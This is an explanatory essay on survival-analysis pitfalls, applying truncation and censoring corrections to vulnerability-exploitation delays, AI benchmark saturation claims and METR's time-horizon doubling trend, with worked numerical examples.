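The old vulnerability enters the risk set at 12 months, so it does not affect the first two rows. The corrected shares are exactly right. An analyst who counted it from its publication would conclude that attackers exploit 52% of vulnerabilities within ten months, when the true share is 67%.

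Kaplan and Meier included this correction in their 1958 paper, though Keiding and Gill, in *Random Truncation Models and Markov Processes*, remark that many later authors missed it. The corrected estimate can be unreliable because few items may be at risk at early ages. If only one is at risk and it has its event, the estimate falls to zero and stays there, even when the data contain much longer delays. Li, Acharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative/Dynamic Time-Dependent ROC Analysis for Left-Truncated and Right-Censored Data*, point out that errors at early ages carry through to every later age, and they ignore events at ages where the risk set is very small. Another solution is to start the curve later and estimate, for example, how many of the vulnerabilities still unexploited after a year remain unexploited for three years.

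The correction also requires the time of entry to be unrelated to the delay, as *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* explains. A catalogue would violate this requirement if it started tracking old vulnerabilities because of rumours that attackers were about to use them.

### When the list contains only finished cases

Ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimation fails on right-truncated data because it uses the wrong risk sets. An item is listed only because its event happened later, so the analyst is using the future to decide which items were at risk in the past. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* repeats the statisticians Andersen and Keiding's rule against this, "do not condition on future".

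For the same three cohorts, a catalogue that was open throughout but lists only exploited vulnerabilities would contain delays of 1, 10 and 30 months from January 2024, 1 and 10 months from January 2025, and 1 month from July 2026. No listed case is censored, so the Kaplan–Meier curve shows only the share of listed delays that have ended, which is half by month 1 and five sixths by month 10. The true shares for all vulnerabilities in the cohorts are one third and two thirds.

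In 1988, Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola published a solution for data on people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions. Researchers wanted to estimate the incubation period, the time from infection to AIDS, but could find patients only once AIDS had developed. The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for such data, explains that the sample included only people who had developed AIDS by 30 June 1986.

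Their method runs time backwards, starting from the longest delays. For each delay j, the analyst looks only at items with at least j months of follow-up. Among those with a delay of *at most* j, what share had a delay of *exactly* j? Truncation can't distort this share, because every item in the comparison had enough time to get onto the list. As Seaman and colleagues define it, this reverse-time hazard is

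g(j) = P(T = j | T ≤ j)

and the share of delays no longer than t is

F(t) = product of (1 − g(j)) over all delays j longer than t

Here is the calculation for the list of six exploited vulnerabilities.

| Delay j | Cohorts followed that long | Cases with delay of at most j | Cases with delay of exactly j | 1 − g(j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | January 2024 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 10 months | January 2024, January 2025 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
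| 1 month | All three | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The share of delays up to 10 months is 2/3, and the share up to 1 month is 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. Both are correct even though the list contains none of the slow cases from the newer cohorts, because the missing information comes from the January 2024 cohort. This works only if old and new cohorts have the same distribution of delays, so an analyst who suspects a trend can't simply pool them.

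### Nothing beyond the longest follow-up

Without the January 2024 cohort, the longest follow-up is 24 months, and the same calculation gives F(1) = 1/2 and F(10) = 1. These are the correct proportions among vulnerabilities with delays of up to 24 months, but the list includes none of the vulnerabilities that take 30 months. Those could be a third of the total, as here, or 99% of it, and only the length of the list would differ.

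The reverse-time method therefore estimates P(T ≤ t | T ≤ longest follow-up). The AIDS data had at most 3.5 years of follow-up for people infected since the start of 1983, and incubation can take longer than that. Right-censored data also stop at the longest follow-up, but the height of the curve at that point shows what share of items are left. With right truncation, the analyst doesn't know that share, so the shares at all earlier times are uncertain too.

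Assuming a shape for the distribution of delays seems to get around the problem. The analyst divides the probability of each observed delay by the probability that the case would be on the list at all:

f(delay) / F(follow-up)

*Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* uses this approach for drug side effects, with databases that contain only people who have already had a reaction. But for delays longer than the longest follow-up, the estimate comes from the assumed shape rather than the data.

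Seaman and colleagues show how much estimates can depend on the choice of model. Their sample was 304 early COVID-19 deaths in England, most with less than 20 days of possible follow-up. The average time from symptoms to death in the sample was 7.1 days. Using a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for delays, they estimated the true mean at 19 or 36 days, depending on what they assumed about the epidemic's growth. Across all the models they tried, the estimated share of eventual deaths taking more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the sample. Models that gave very different estimates for long delays could look much the same over the range of delays that the data could test.

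For example, if delays follow an exponential distribution and every item has six months of follow-up, true mean delays of 12, 24 and 48 months produce observed means of 2.75, 2.88 and 2.94 months. An analyst would have to detect a difference of a few days to tell a mean delay of one year from a mean delay of four years.

### Comparing whole cohorts over a fixed window

In the same example, 39%, 22% and 12% of the three cohorts would have had their event within six months. These figures are easy to tell apart, and calculating them requires only one extra piece of information, the number of items that have *not* had an event. So the simplest safe comparison is the share of each whole cohort that had an event within the same fixed window, using only cohorts observed for the full window.

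Kaplan and Meier call this the reduced-sample estimate and compare it with their own. In their example, a laboratory starts testing 100 items at the beginning of 1955 and 1,000 more at the beginning of 1956, and stops at the end of that year. In the first batch, 70 items fail in their first year and 15 in their second. In the second batch, 750 fail in their only year of testing.

A two-year window leaves out the second batch and gives an estimated two-year survival rate of 15 out of 100, or 15%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses both batches for the first year (280 of 1,100 survive) and the first batch for the second year (15 of 30), which gives 12.7%. Counting all the failures but ignoring the 250 items with only one year of follow-up would give 15 out of 850, or less than 2%.

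The Kaplan–Meier estimate is usually a little more precise because it uses more data, but it assumes that the two batches wear out in the same way. In a trend chart, whether the cohorts behave alike is the question being studied. The fixed window doesn't need that assumption, and anyone can check the result with a calculator, but it loses the newest cohorts and everything that happens after the window closes. Analysts can reduce this loss by using several windows, such as 7, 30 and 365 days, and ending each line at the last cohort to complete its window. They also have to wait for late reports or estimate how many are still missing, which a later section covers.

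A list of finished cases doesn't include the total number of cases, so an analyst can only compare delays among cases that finished within a fixed window. For example, an analyst could take all exploitations that happened within 90 days and track the share that happened within 7 days. A rise in that share would be evidence that attackers were getting faster among those cases, but not that they were exploiting a larger share of all vulnerabilities.

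### Items that never have the event

Attackers will probably never exploit most published vulnerabilities, so the median delay to exploitation for published vulnerabilities as a whole probably doesn't exist. Kaplan–Meier estimation can still handle such data, as long as nobody extends the curve past the observed period. If half of a sample dies on the first day and the other half is alive after 1,000 days, Kaplan and Meier recommend reporting 50% survival *at 1,000 days* rather than 50% survival for ever.

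This makes the word "faster" ambiguous. When events are rare, doubling the share of items that ever have one roughly doubles the hazard, even if those items' delays stay the same. Comparing several time windows helps to distinguish more exploitation from earlier exploitation. If the shares exploited within 7, 30 and 365 days all double, attackers are exploiting more vulnerabilities on the same schedule. If the 7-day share doubles but the 365-day share doesn't change, they are exploiting the same number sooner. A list of finished cases shows the first kind of change only as a larger count.

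Some items drop out because another event makes the event being studied impossible, as when a company withdraws a product before anyone attacks it. If the analyst treats these items as censored, the estimate describes what would have happened if the product had stayed in use. To find out how many vulnerabilities attackers actually exploit, the analyst has to count withdrawal as a separate outcome.

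### Testing for a difference between cohorts

The *log-rank test* compares whole survival curves. At each event time, it calculates the number of events expected in each cohort if all items at risk had the same hazard, then adds up the differences between the observed and expected counts.

Suppose the ten items in the first example are compared with ten newer ones. The newer cohort has two events at month 1 and two at month 3, and follow-up of the other six items ends at month 4. The average observed delay is 3.3 months in the older cohort and 2 months in the newer one, an apparent fall of 40%. If the two cohorts really had the same pattern of delays, each month's events would be expected to split in proportion to the items still at risk. At month 1 the newer cohort has 10 of the 20 items at risk, so it would be expected to have 1.5 of the three events. At month 3 it has 8 of 15, so it would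 be expected to have 1.6 of the three. It had four events in total, compared with the expected 3.1, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 40% of the time. The expected count excludes the older cohort's event at month 6 because no newer item had been followed that long.

*Cox regression* extends this to a trend over many cohorts and allows for other differences between items:

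h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard and x could be the year of publication. If e^β is 1.2, the hazard at every age is 20% higher for each later year. The model assumes that this ratio is the same at every age. If AI sped up attacks only in the first week, a single ratio would blend that week with all the others, and separate estimates for different age windows would be more informative.

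Cox regression handles right-censoring but has to be adapted to handle truncation. Zilberstein and colleagues simulated a heart transplant study that enrolled patients three years after their operations. The standard model greatly overestimated how long the transplant would last in some patients, while a model that accounted for the late enrollment recovered the right coefficients. They also proved that, when the baseline hazard is unknown, fitting software can stop at a wrong answer even if the model is correct.

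Right truncation can also hide a real difference between groups. The *coxrt vignette* simulates two groups whose hazards differ by a factor of 7.4. When follow-up is very short, the observed delays in the two groups look almost identical, because only the fastest cases in either group have had time to appear. In the AIDS data, if nobody's incubation took longer than the 3.5 years of follow-up, people aged 59 or younger developed the disease at 3.2 times the rate of older people. If 55% of the older group took longer, the ratio would be 7.7. The data can't show which assumption is right, so the vignette recommends reporting the whole range.

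The guide's method assumes that the length of follow-up is unrelated to the characteristic under study. It therefore can't test for a trend by start date, since the start date determines the length of follow-up. Seaman and colleagues describe Brookmeyer and Liao's regression on the reverse-time hazard, which can test for such a trend. It is also limited to delays shorter than the longest follow-up.

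### How the assumptions fail

All these methods require censoring to be unrelated to the delay, given what the analyst knows about each item. In the first example, the estimate of 42% assumes that the four items that left by month 4 were typical of those that stayed. The share with an event by month 6 would be 70% if they left because their events were about to happen, and 30% if they left because they were especially safe. Kaplan and Meier show that an analyst can never detect such a dependence from event and censoring times alone, because a model with independent censoring will always fit them equally well. The analyst needs outside information, such as why observation stopped. The failed human attempts behind METR's time horizons raise the same problem.

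A real trend causes a similar failure. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a surgical technique that changed five years before the analysis. Patients who had the new operation have less than five years of follow-up, so a pooled curve beyond five years describes only the old one. Grouping patients by start date and drawing a curve for each group solves this, but the curves are shorter and the samples are smaller.

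Separate curves for each cohort don't help if the entry rules change, because the cohorts then contain different kinds of items. For example, comparing CVE cohorts from before and after the influx of WordPress plugin flaws would be misleading even with perfect follow-up, unless the analyst compared plugins with plugins.

Many real lists are cut off at both ends. Vazquez and Xie (2025) give the AIDS data as an example in *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression*. To be included, a diagnosis had to come after doctors discovered the disease and before the study ended. The Zero Day Clock's data have much the same structure. Special methods exist for this *double truncation*, and correcting only one end leaves the bias from the other. *CenSoc*, which publishes US death records with the same problem, describes its data as "deaths without denominators"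 and warns that ordinary regression will make real effects look too small. Charniga and colleagues advise against adjusting for both right truncation and dynamical bias, because doing so can overcorrect and make the estimated delay too long.

Prediction models can also fail, less obviously, by learning the cutoff date. Xu and colleagues simulated patients whose risk was unrelated to their records or the date, but whose records contained clues to when they were made. They trained a model to predict events within five years and measured its AUC, the probability of ranking a random case above a random non-case. It scored 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5. The model had learned to recognize recent records, which could already count as cases if an event came quickly but could not count as non-cases until five years had passed.

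Cox regression resisted this error, scoring 0.45, as long as follow-up ended in the same way for everyone. Its score rose to 0.82 when the simulation recorded events promptly but confirmed the absence of an event only at occasional check-ups. Vulnerability data may well have this asymmetry, since news reports cover attacks but not months without them.

The researchers then found the same fault in 25,511 real mammograms taken between 2013 and 2020. With follow-up ending in August 2020, the scan date alone predicted the five-year cancer label with an AUC of 0.96, and a model given only the images had an AUC of 0.86. After they extended follow-up to August 2025 and retrained the model, the AUC fell to 0.55 for the date and 0.68 for the model. In the simulations, reweighting the existing records to allow for censoring had hardly any effect, because reweighting cannot supply five-year outcomes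 that have not yet been observed.

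## Are AI benchmarks being solved faster than before?

It is probably not true that each new benchmark is solved sooner than the last. Models saturated GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, within a year, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, lasted about two years. AI models are improving quickly, as scores on unchanged tests show. But a benchmark's lifetime also depends on how hard its designers made it, which questions they kept and what counts as solving it.

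### The chart behind the claim

The claim owes much of its popularity to a chart that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) published in *Dynabench*, a paper about a platform for building tests that change as models improve. They wrote that models used to take decades to surpass estimated human performance on a benchmark, and now routinely do so within a few years. Three of them helped to update the chart in 2023, in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, which gives the formula for the height of each line:

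scaled score = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so every line starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches human performance. The version widely circulated today is Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*. It covers 12 benchmarks, and in November 2026 its data still ended in 2023. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), cites it as showing an "ever increasing pace of saturation".

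A chart that ends in 2023 can show models reaching human level on a 2021 benchmark only if they did so within about two years. On MNIST, a 1998 test of reading handwritten digits, they had 25 years. The chart includes an unfinished line for the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, but anyone who compares only the lines that reach human level will find that the recent ones are all short. The early benchmarks that people remember are skewed toward ones that took a long time. MNIST is remembered partly because it stayed useful for so long, and people would probably have forgotten a 1998 benchmark that a model beat in six months.

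The scaling also affects how steep the lines look. If a benchmark starts at 80% and people score 90%, a ten-point gain takes its line to the human level. If it starts at 30% and people still score 90%, the same gain covers only a sixth of the distance.

By 2023, Contextual AI had noticed that the progress lines for benchmarks released after GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE were slightly less steep, because researchers had responded with much harder tests. Some well-known later benchmarks weren't solved in steadily less time either.

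| Benchmark | Released | Result | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | Saturated | Within 1 year |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Over 90% by January 2025 | At most 52 months |
| GPQA | November 2023 | Saturated by winter 2025 | About 2 years |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 94% by September 2026 | At most 22 months |
| GDPx | November 2026 | Best model at 12% | Unsolved after 1 month |

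The figure for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a harder replacement. The GPQA date is a judgement in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. The score for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, comes from Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced GDPx, which covers fields from chip design to law. Five well-known tests with different criteria for being solved can't establish a trend, but they do show that not every benchmark is solved sooner than the one before.

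### Counting the unsolved benchmarks

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and counted a benchmark as solved once any of the companies' models scored 80%. Models had solved 27. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. They concluded that models had already surpassed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, "indicating rapid saturation".

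The paper's numbers don't quite support this claim. Ten of the unsolved benchmarks came out before 2025, so even if all 27 solved ones did too, models had solved at most 27 of the 37 benchmarks released before 2025, or 73%.

More importantly, unsolved benchmarks would be mostly recent even if models were not solving them any faster than before. Suppose designers release ten benchmarks every January, and models always solve two of each ten by the end of the first year and two more each year after that, until all ten are solved after five years. At the end of 2025, 14 of the 20 unsolved benchmarks (70%) come from the last two years. If the number of releases doubles every year, this share rises to 90%, close to the 92% that Deveci and Ataman found. They also report that adoption of most kinds of benchmark rose markedly after 2023.

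In this example, a Kaplan–Meier curve that includes the unsolved benchmarks as right-censored cases gives the correct median lifetime of three years. To draw the curve, an analyst needs the release date of every benchmark and, for those that have been solved, the date a model solved them.

The newest systematic study has release dates but not solving dates. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks that were between 1 and 114 months old. They define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling, and they measure this with an index:

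saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. But the index measures only how tightly the top models' scores cluster, not whether models have solved the benchmark, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. It also calculates the standard error as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n* questions, to stop very large tests from dominating. On a 2,500-question test, top-five scores running from 7% to 10% give an index of 0.75, while scores from 93% to 97% give 0.43. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster of low scores doesn't mean models can do the task.

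Researchers found high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old, a difference that could easily be chance. That the difference is so small could support the popular claim that newer benchmarks saturate faster. If every benchmark faced the same constant risk of saturation and 54.5% had saturated by 80 months, only about 11% would have done so by 12 months, well below the 42.9% found in the younger group.

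But the sample makes this hard to judge. The researchers drew mainly on benchmarks that appeared in at least five developer reports from 2022 to 2025 and required a reasonably current leaderboard. Old benchmarks that were quickly saturated and then abandoned are therefore probably missing. Some new benchmarks may also count as saturated because every model does badly on them. A snapshot can't separate these explanations, and the researchers call for data that track leaderboards over time.

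### Keeping the questions that models fail

Many benchmark designers keep only the questions that current models get wrong. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 questions, and the designer keeps the ones it fails in a single attempt. About 750 remain, and the model's score on them is 0%. On a second run, the same model will score about 25%, because its chance on each question hasn't changed. A chart that started from the first result would show a gain of about 25 points even though the model hadn't improved.

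Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes this effect smaller. If p is the chance of a correct answer to a question and the designer requires k failures, then

expected score on rerun = sum of p(1 − p)^k / sum of (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 200 questions, a 25% chance for each of another 300, and no chance for the other 500. If a benchmark keeps only the questions the model failed on one attempt, its expected score when rerun on them is about 10%. If the benchmark keeps only the questions the model failed on all five attempts, the expected score is about 3%, because repeated testing removes most of the questions that the model sometimes gets right.

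*Humanity's Last Exam* describes a filter of this kind. Its makers tried each submitted question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed, which for multiple-choice questions meant doing worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for the reviewers, who helped reduce them to the final 2,500. On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. The makers attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

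Apart from the problem of randomness, filtering also lowers the scores of the particular models used to filter. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 250 of 1,000 questions, with only as much overlap as chance would produce. If a designer removes the 250 questions the first model can answer, that model scores 0% on the remaining questions every time it is run, while the second scores 25%. If the second model came out a year later, its score would look like a breakthrough, even though the two are equally capable. Kiela and colleagues saw a related risk in tests built against one model, and began building them against two models with different designs.

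Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys and models answer 80% of the others correctly, the filter keeps the 190 sound questions they miss and all 50 faulty ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 21%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, which raised the scores of eight leading models by 7–10 points on average. Such errors make a benchmark seem to last longer, because even a perfect model can't reach 90% if a fifth of the answers are wrong.

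Researchers sometimes filter in the opposite direction. *FUSE* (2026), which tests ways of choosing the best of many answers, uses 649 questions from the exam and leaves out any that received no correct response. A single answer was right 52.1% of the time on this subset. Leaving out those questions was sensible for comparing selection methods, but charting the 52.1% next to scores from the full exam would exaggerate progress.

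### Aiming just beyond current models

Benchmark designers also choose how far ahead of current models to aim. Roughly,

benchmark lifetime = distance from current models to a solution / speed of progress

A lead author on METR's time-horizon study writes that METR, like most developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, and that this could introduce selection bias. If designers predict progress accurately and all aim two years ahead, every benchmark will last two years, however fast AI improves. Benchmark lifetimes get shorter when designers underestimate progress or aim less far ahead.

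If designers follow advice to make new benchmarks harder, benchmarks will last longer without any slowdown in AI. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models start at 0.1–10% on a new test and considers a test dead if they start at 80%. It also repeats a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models three times as good would still score zero.

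Evaluators meanwhile retire old tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, released the fifth version of its Intelligence Index. It removed three tests, replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 questions, and dropped the saturated questions from a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 "legacy" tests, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, compared with nine in the current index.

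This keeps the index useful for comparing today's models but makes scores from different versions a poor guide to progress. The best model scored 58 on the new version. Its lead over the best open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained model, widened from 3 points to 12. The wider gap could reflect the harder tests as much as any change in the models. The company launched a separate Progress Index to track capabilities over time on a single scale.

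AI companies also drop benchmarks. Deveci and Ataman found that once a model family does well on a benchmark, its developer uses that benchmark less or not at all for later models. This can bias even a proper survival analysis. If a company stops reporting a benchmark when its model reaches 78%, the benchmark stays below the 80% threshold in the data, though the next model would very likely have passed 80%. Censoring then depends on how close the benchmark was to being solved, which violates the main assumption of Kaplan–Meier estimation.

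### What counts as solved?

Both sides cite GPQA. The METR researcher's post says that it was incredibly hard for AI in early 2024 and that models were saturating it scarcely a year later. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says the same test had "remarkable staying power". Both descriptions are defensible. Grok 4 scored 87% on the Diamond version in July 2025, 20 months after GPQA's release, so the test was solved by then under an 80% threshold but not under a 90% one.

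The choice can matter even more when reliability is part of the definition. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four. The top five models answered 96–98% of single prompts correctly, but they got all four prompts in a family right only 85.8% of the time on average. With a 95% threshold, models had solved this benchmark on the day it came out or hadn't solved it at all, depending on which score the analyst used. (The designers chose prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general.)

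*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that scores on some benchmarks stagnated and then suddenly jumped. An analyst who treats the first plateau on such a benchmark as saturation records too short a lifetime for it.

The starting date is just as flexible. Models may already be close to solving a test when it appears, because writing and checking the questions takes months. Counting from the first draft would give a longer lifetime than counting from publication. Lifetimes also depend on how revisions are counted. The current Artificial Analysis index uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, while version 2.1 is on the legacy list. Counting each version as a new benchmark gives many short lifetimes, some of which only show how often the designers update their work.

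### How much of the speed is real?

The best evidence of rapid progress comes from tests whose questions were fixed in advance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year* reports that GPQA Diamond scores rose from 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023 to 87% for Grok 4 two years later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that leading models gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

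Question filtering can't explain gains this large. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the first published scores already included any questions that models got right by luck when rerun, and no score was above 14%. Models may have learned some answers from public copies of the tests, but they also do well on new problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch of First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research-level problems from current mathematics.

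Progress can be fast without accelerating, though. Scores on a fixed test usually follow an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. On a standard logistic curve, a model that improves at a steady rate takes about as long to go from 5% to 13% as from 38% to 62%. A sudden surge on one benchmark may therefore mean only that models have reached the questions of medium difficulty.

Better evidence of acceleration is that designers now have to make tests much harder for them to last as long. In its article on classic reasoning benchmarks, Epoch AI argues that benchmarks made of text-only, easily graded questions that experts can answer in a few hours are obsolete, and suggests using problems that no human has solved. The METR researcher estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. If FrontierMath's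 advanced problems lasted less than two years and GLUE's ordinary language tasks lasted about one, the models of 2024–26 probably improved more per year. But confirming this would require a common scale of difficulty, which benchmark lifetimes don't provide.

A direct test of the popular claim would be to count how many of all the benchmarks released in a given year, including the obscure ones, reached the same threshold within 24 months. GDPx would be in the 2026 cohort, and its 24 months end in November 2028.

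## Does the choice of models bend the time-horizon trend?

The choice of models probably bends the trend only a little. Testing more models each year could make the doubling time of METR's time horizons look about a tenth shorter than it is. But the published doubling time has fallen by almost half, from about seven months in March 2025 to about 3.6 months in November 2026. Faster progress by newer models, revised tasks and a later starting date matter much more.

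### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where good timings are missing. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips takes 8 hours.

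Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). If a is 3, b is 0.6 and lengths are in minutes, the horizon is 32 minutes. The curve then predicts 35% success on 64-minute tasks and 80% success on tasks of about 6.5 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore about five times the 80% horizon, close to the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

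The last step is to fit the straight line described in the first section, which relates the logarithm of the horizon to the release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The exponential growth is therefore a finding rather than an assumption.

The logistic curve can't guarantee a straight trend. Some critics suspect it makes one almost inevitable, because they could roughly reproduce the trend from only each model's overall success rate and the list of task lengths. But if there are ten tasks for every doubling of length, solving five more raises a model's horizon by about half a doubling at any stage. The trend is straight only if models gain tasks at a roughly steady rate, which the curve doesn't determine. Defenders of the chart also replaced the logistic with much cruder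 curves and still found exponential growth.

### From seven months to 3.6

The March 2025 estimate of about seven months came from 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. Kwa and colleagues noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but when they excluded the very short tasks and looked only at 2023–2025, the growth rate was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. The starting date therefore made little difference.

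METR kept adding models during 2025 without changing the tasks. Mainly because of the new models, the doubling time by the end of the year was 6.4 months for the whole series and 5.4 months for models since 2023.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

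| Models in the line | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The often-quoted figure of "about four months" is the 131 days in the middle row. The fall from 196 to 131 days combines the effects of a later starting date and new tasks. These effects interact, so the split between them depends on which change is made first, and neither split is more correct. If the starting date is moved first, the later start accounts for about 31 days and the new tasks for 34. If the tasks are changed first, the later start accounts for about 66 days and the new tasks for almost none.

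Version 1.1 also has fewer models, since METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33. The smaller set doesn't seem to have caused the steeper line. METR lists old and new estimates for seven models, from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. A line through these seven gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old estimates and 138 with the new ones. The doubling time therefore falls by about a fifth even when the models stay the same, which matches the fall in METR's own comparison.

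The move from Vivaria to Inspect may have contributed. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems and concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes. But the time-horizon estimate for GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. A line through the five has a doubling time of about 122 days with Vivaria and 105 with Inspect. Five noisy estimates are too few to establish whether the move made the trend steeper, and three models that METR ran on the new tasks scored almost the same with either system.

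METR changed the fitting in March 2026, when it corrected the modelling mistake described in the first section. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend using a single value of b for all models, where METR gives each model its own. The shared value predicts held-out results better on 11 of their 12 measures.

The November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, changed the tasks again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, inside the 95% interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023. The drop from 131 days is therefore weak evidence of a further acceleration, especially as the tasks and the models changed together. Testing the same models on both sets of tasks would separate the two effects,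 as it did in January.

Summaries can oversimplify the history. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, but the original paper reported seven months.

### Where the line begins

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, the first hint of a faster trend came in METR's original report, which mentioned a possible doubling every three to five months from 2024, based on only six data points. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR soon fitted a line through both years, on the same older tasks, and got 109 days, faster than the post's estimate for either year. The post's estimates stopped in August, while METR's line included models up to November.

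Trends fitted over short periods have unstable slopes because the points have little horizontal spread. Suppose the true doubling time is always seven months, METR measures four models a year, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Then 95% of fitted doubling times would fall between 6.6 and 7.4 months with seven years of data, but between 5.2 and 10.8 months with two years. An analyst who tries several starting dates and reports the most striking result will find a false acceleration even more often than these ranges imply.

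Still, random error of this size would very rarely turn a seven-month doubling time into the three months (89 days) that METR found for models since 2024. Something else must have changed, and part of the change may come from using human time as the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both count as a tenfold gain.

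Models crossed this easy stretch just when the trend seemed to speed up. In version 1.1, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to about 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). That is 3.5 doublings in nine months, or one every 82 days, and almost three quarters of those doublings were below 30 minutes.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, a doubling every 113 days. The easy stretch can't explain this growth, because all of it was above 30 minutes. Most of the models from this period also came out after Kwa and colleagues had raised the possibility of a faster trend, so their results are new evidence for testing it. A comparison of two models is imprecise, but it suggests that much of the acceleration is real.

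### The luck of the record-holder

A chart of the frontier follows the models with the longest measured horizons. Each measurement reflects both ability and luck, and the model that comes top will usually have had good luck. Suppose that several equally capable models come out in a year, again with independent random errors of half a doubling. The expected error of the highest measurement is

expected error = 0.5 × c(n)

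where c(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Equally capable models measured in a year | Expected error of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 doublings |
| 5 | 0.58 doublings |
| 10 | 0.77 doublings |
| 20 | 0.93 doublings |

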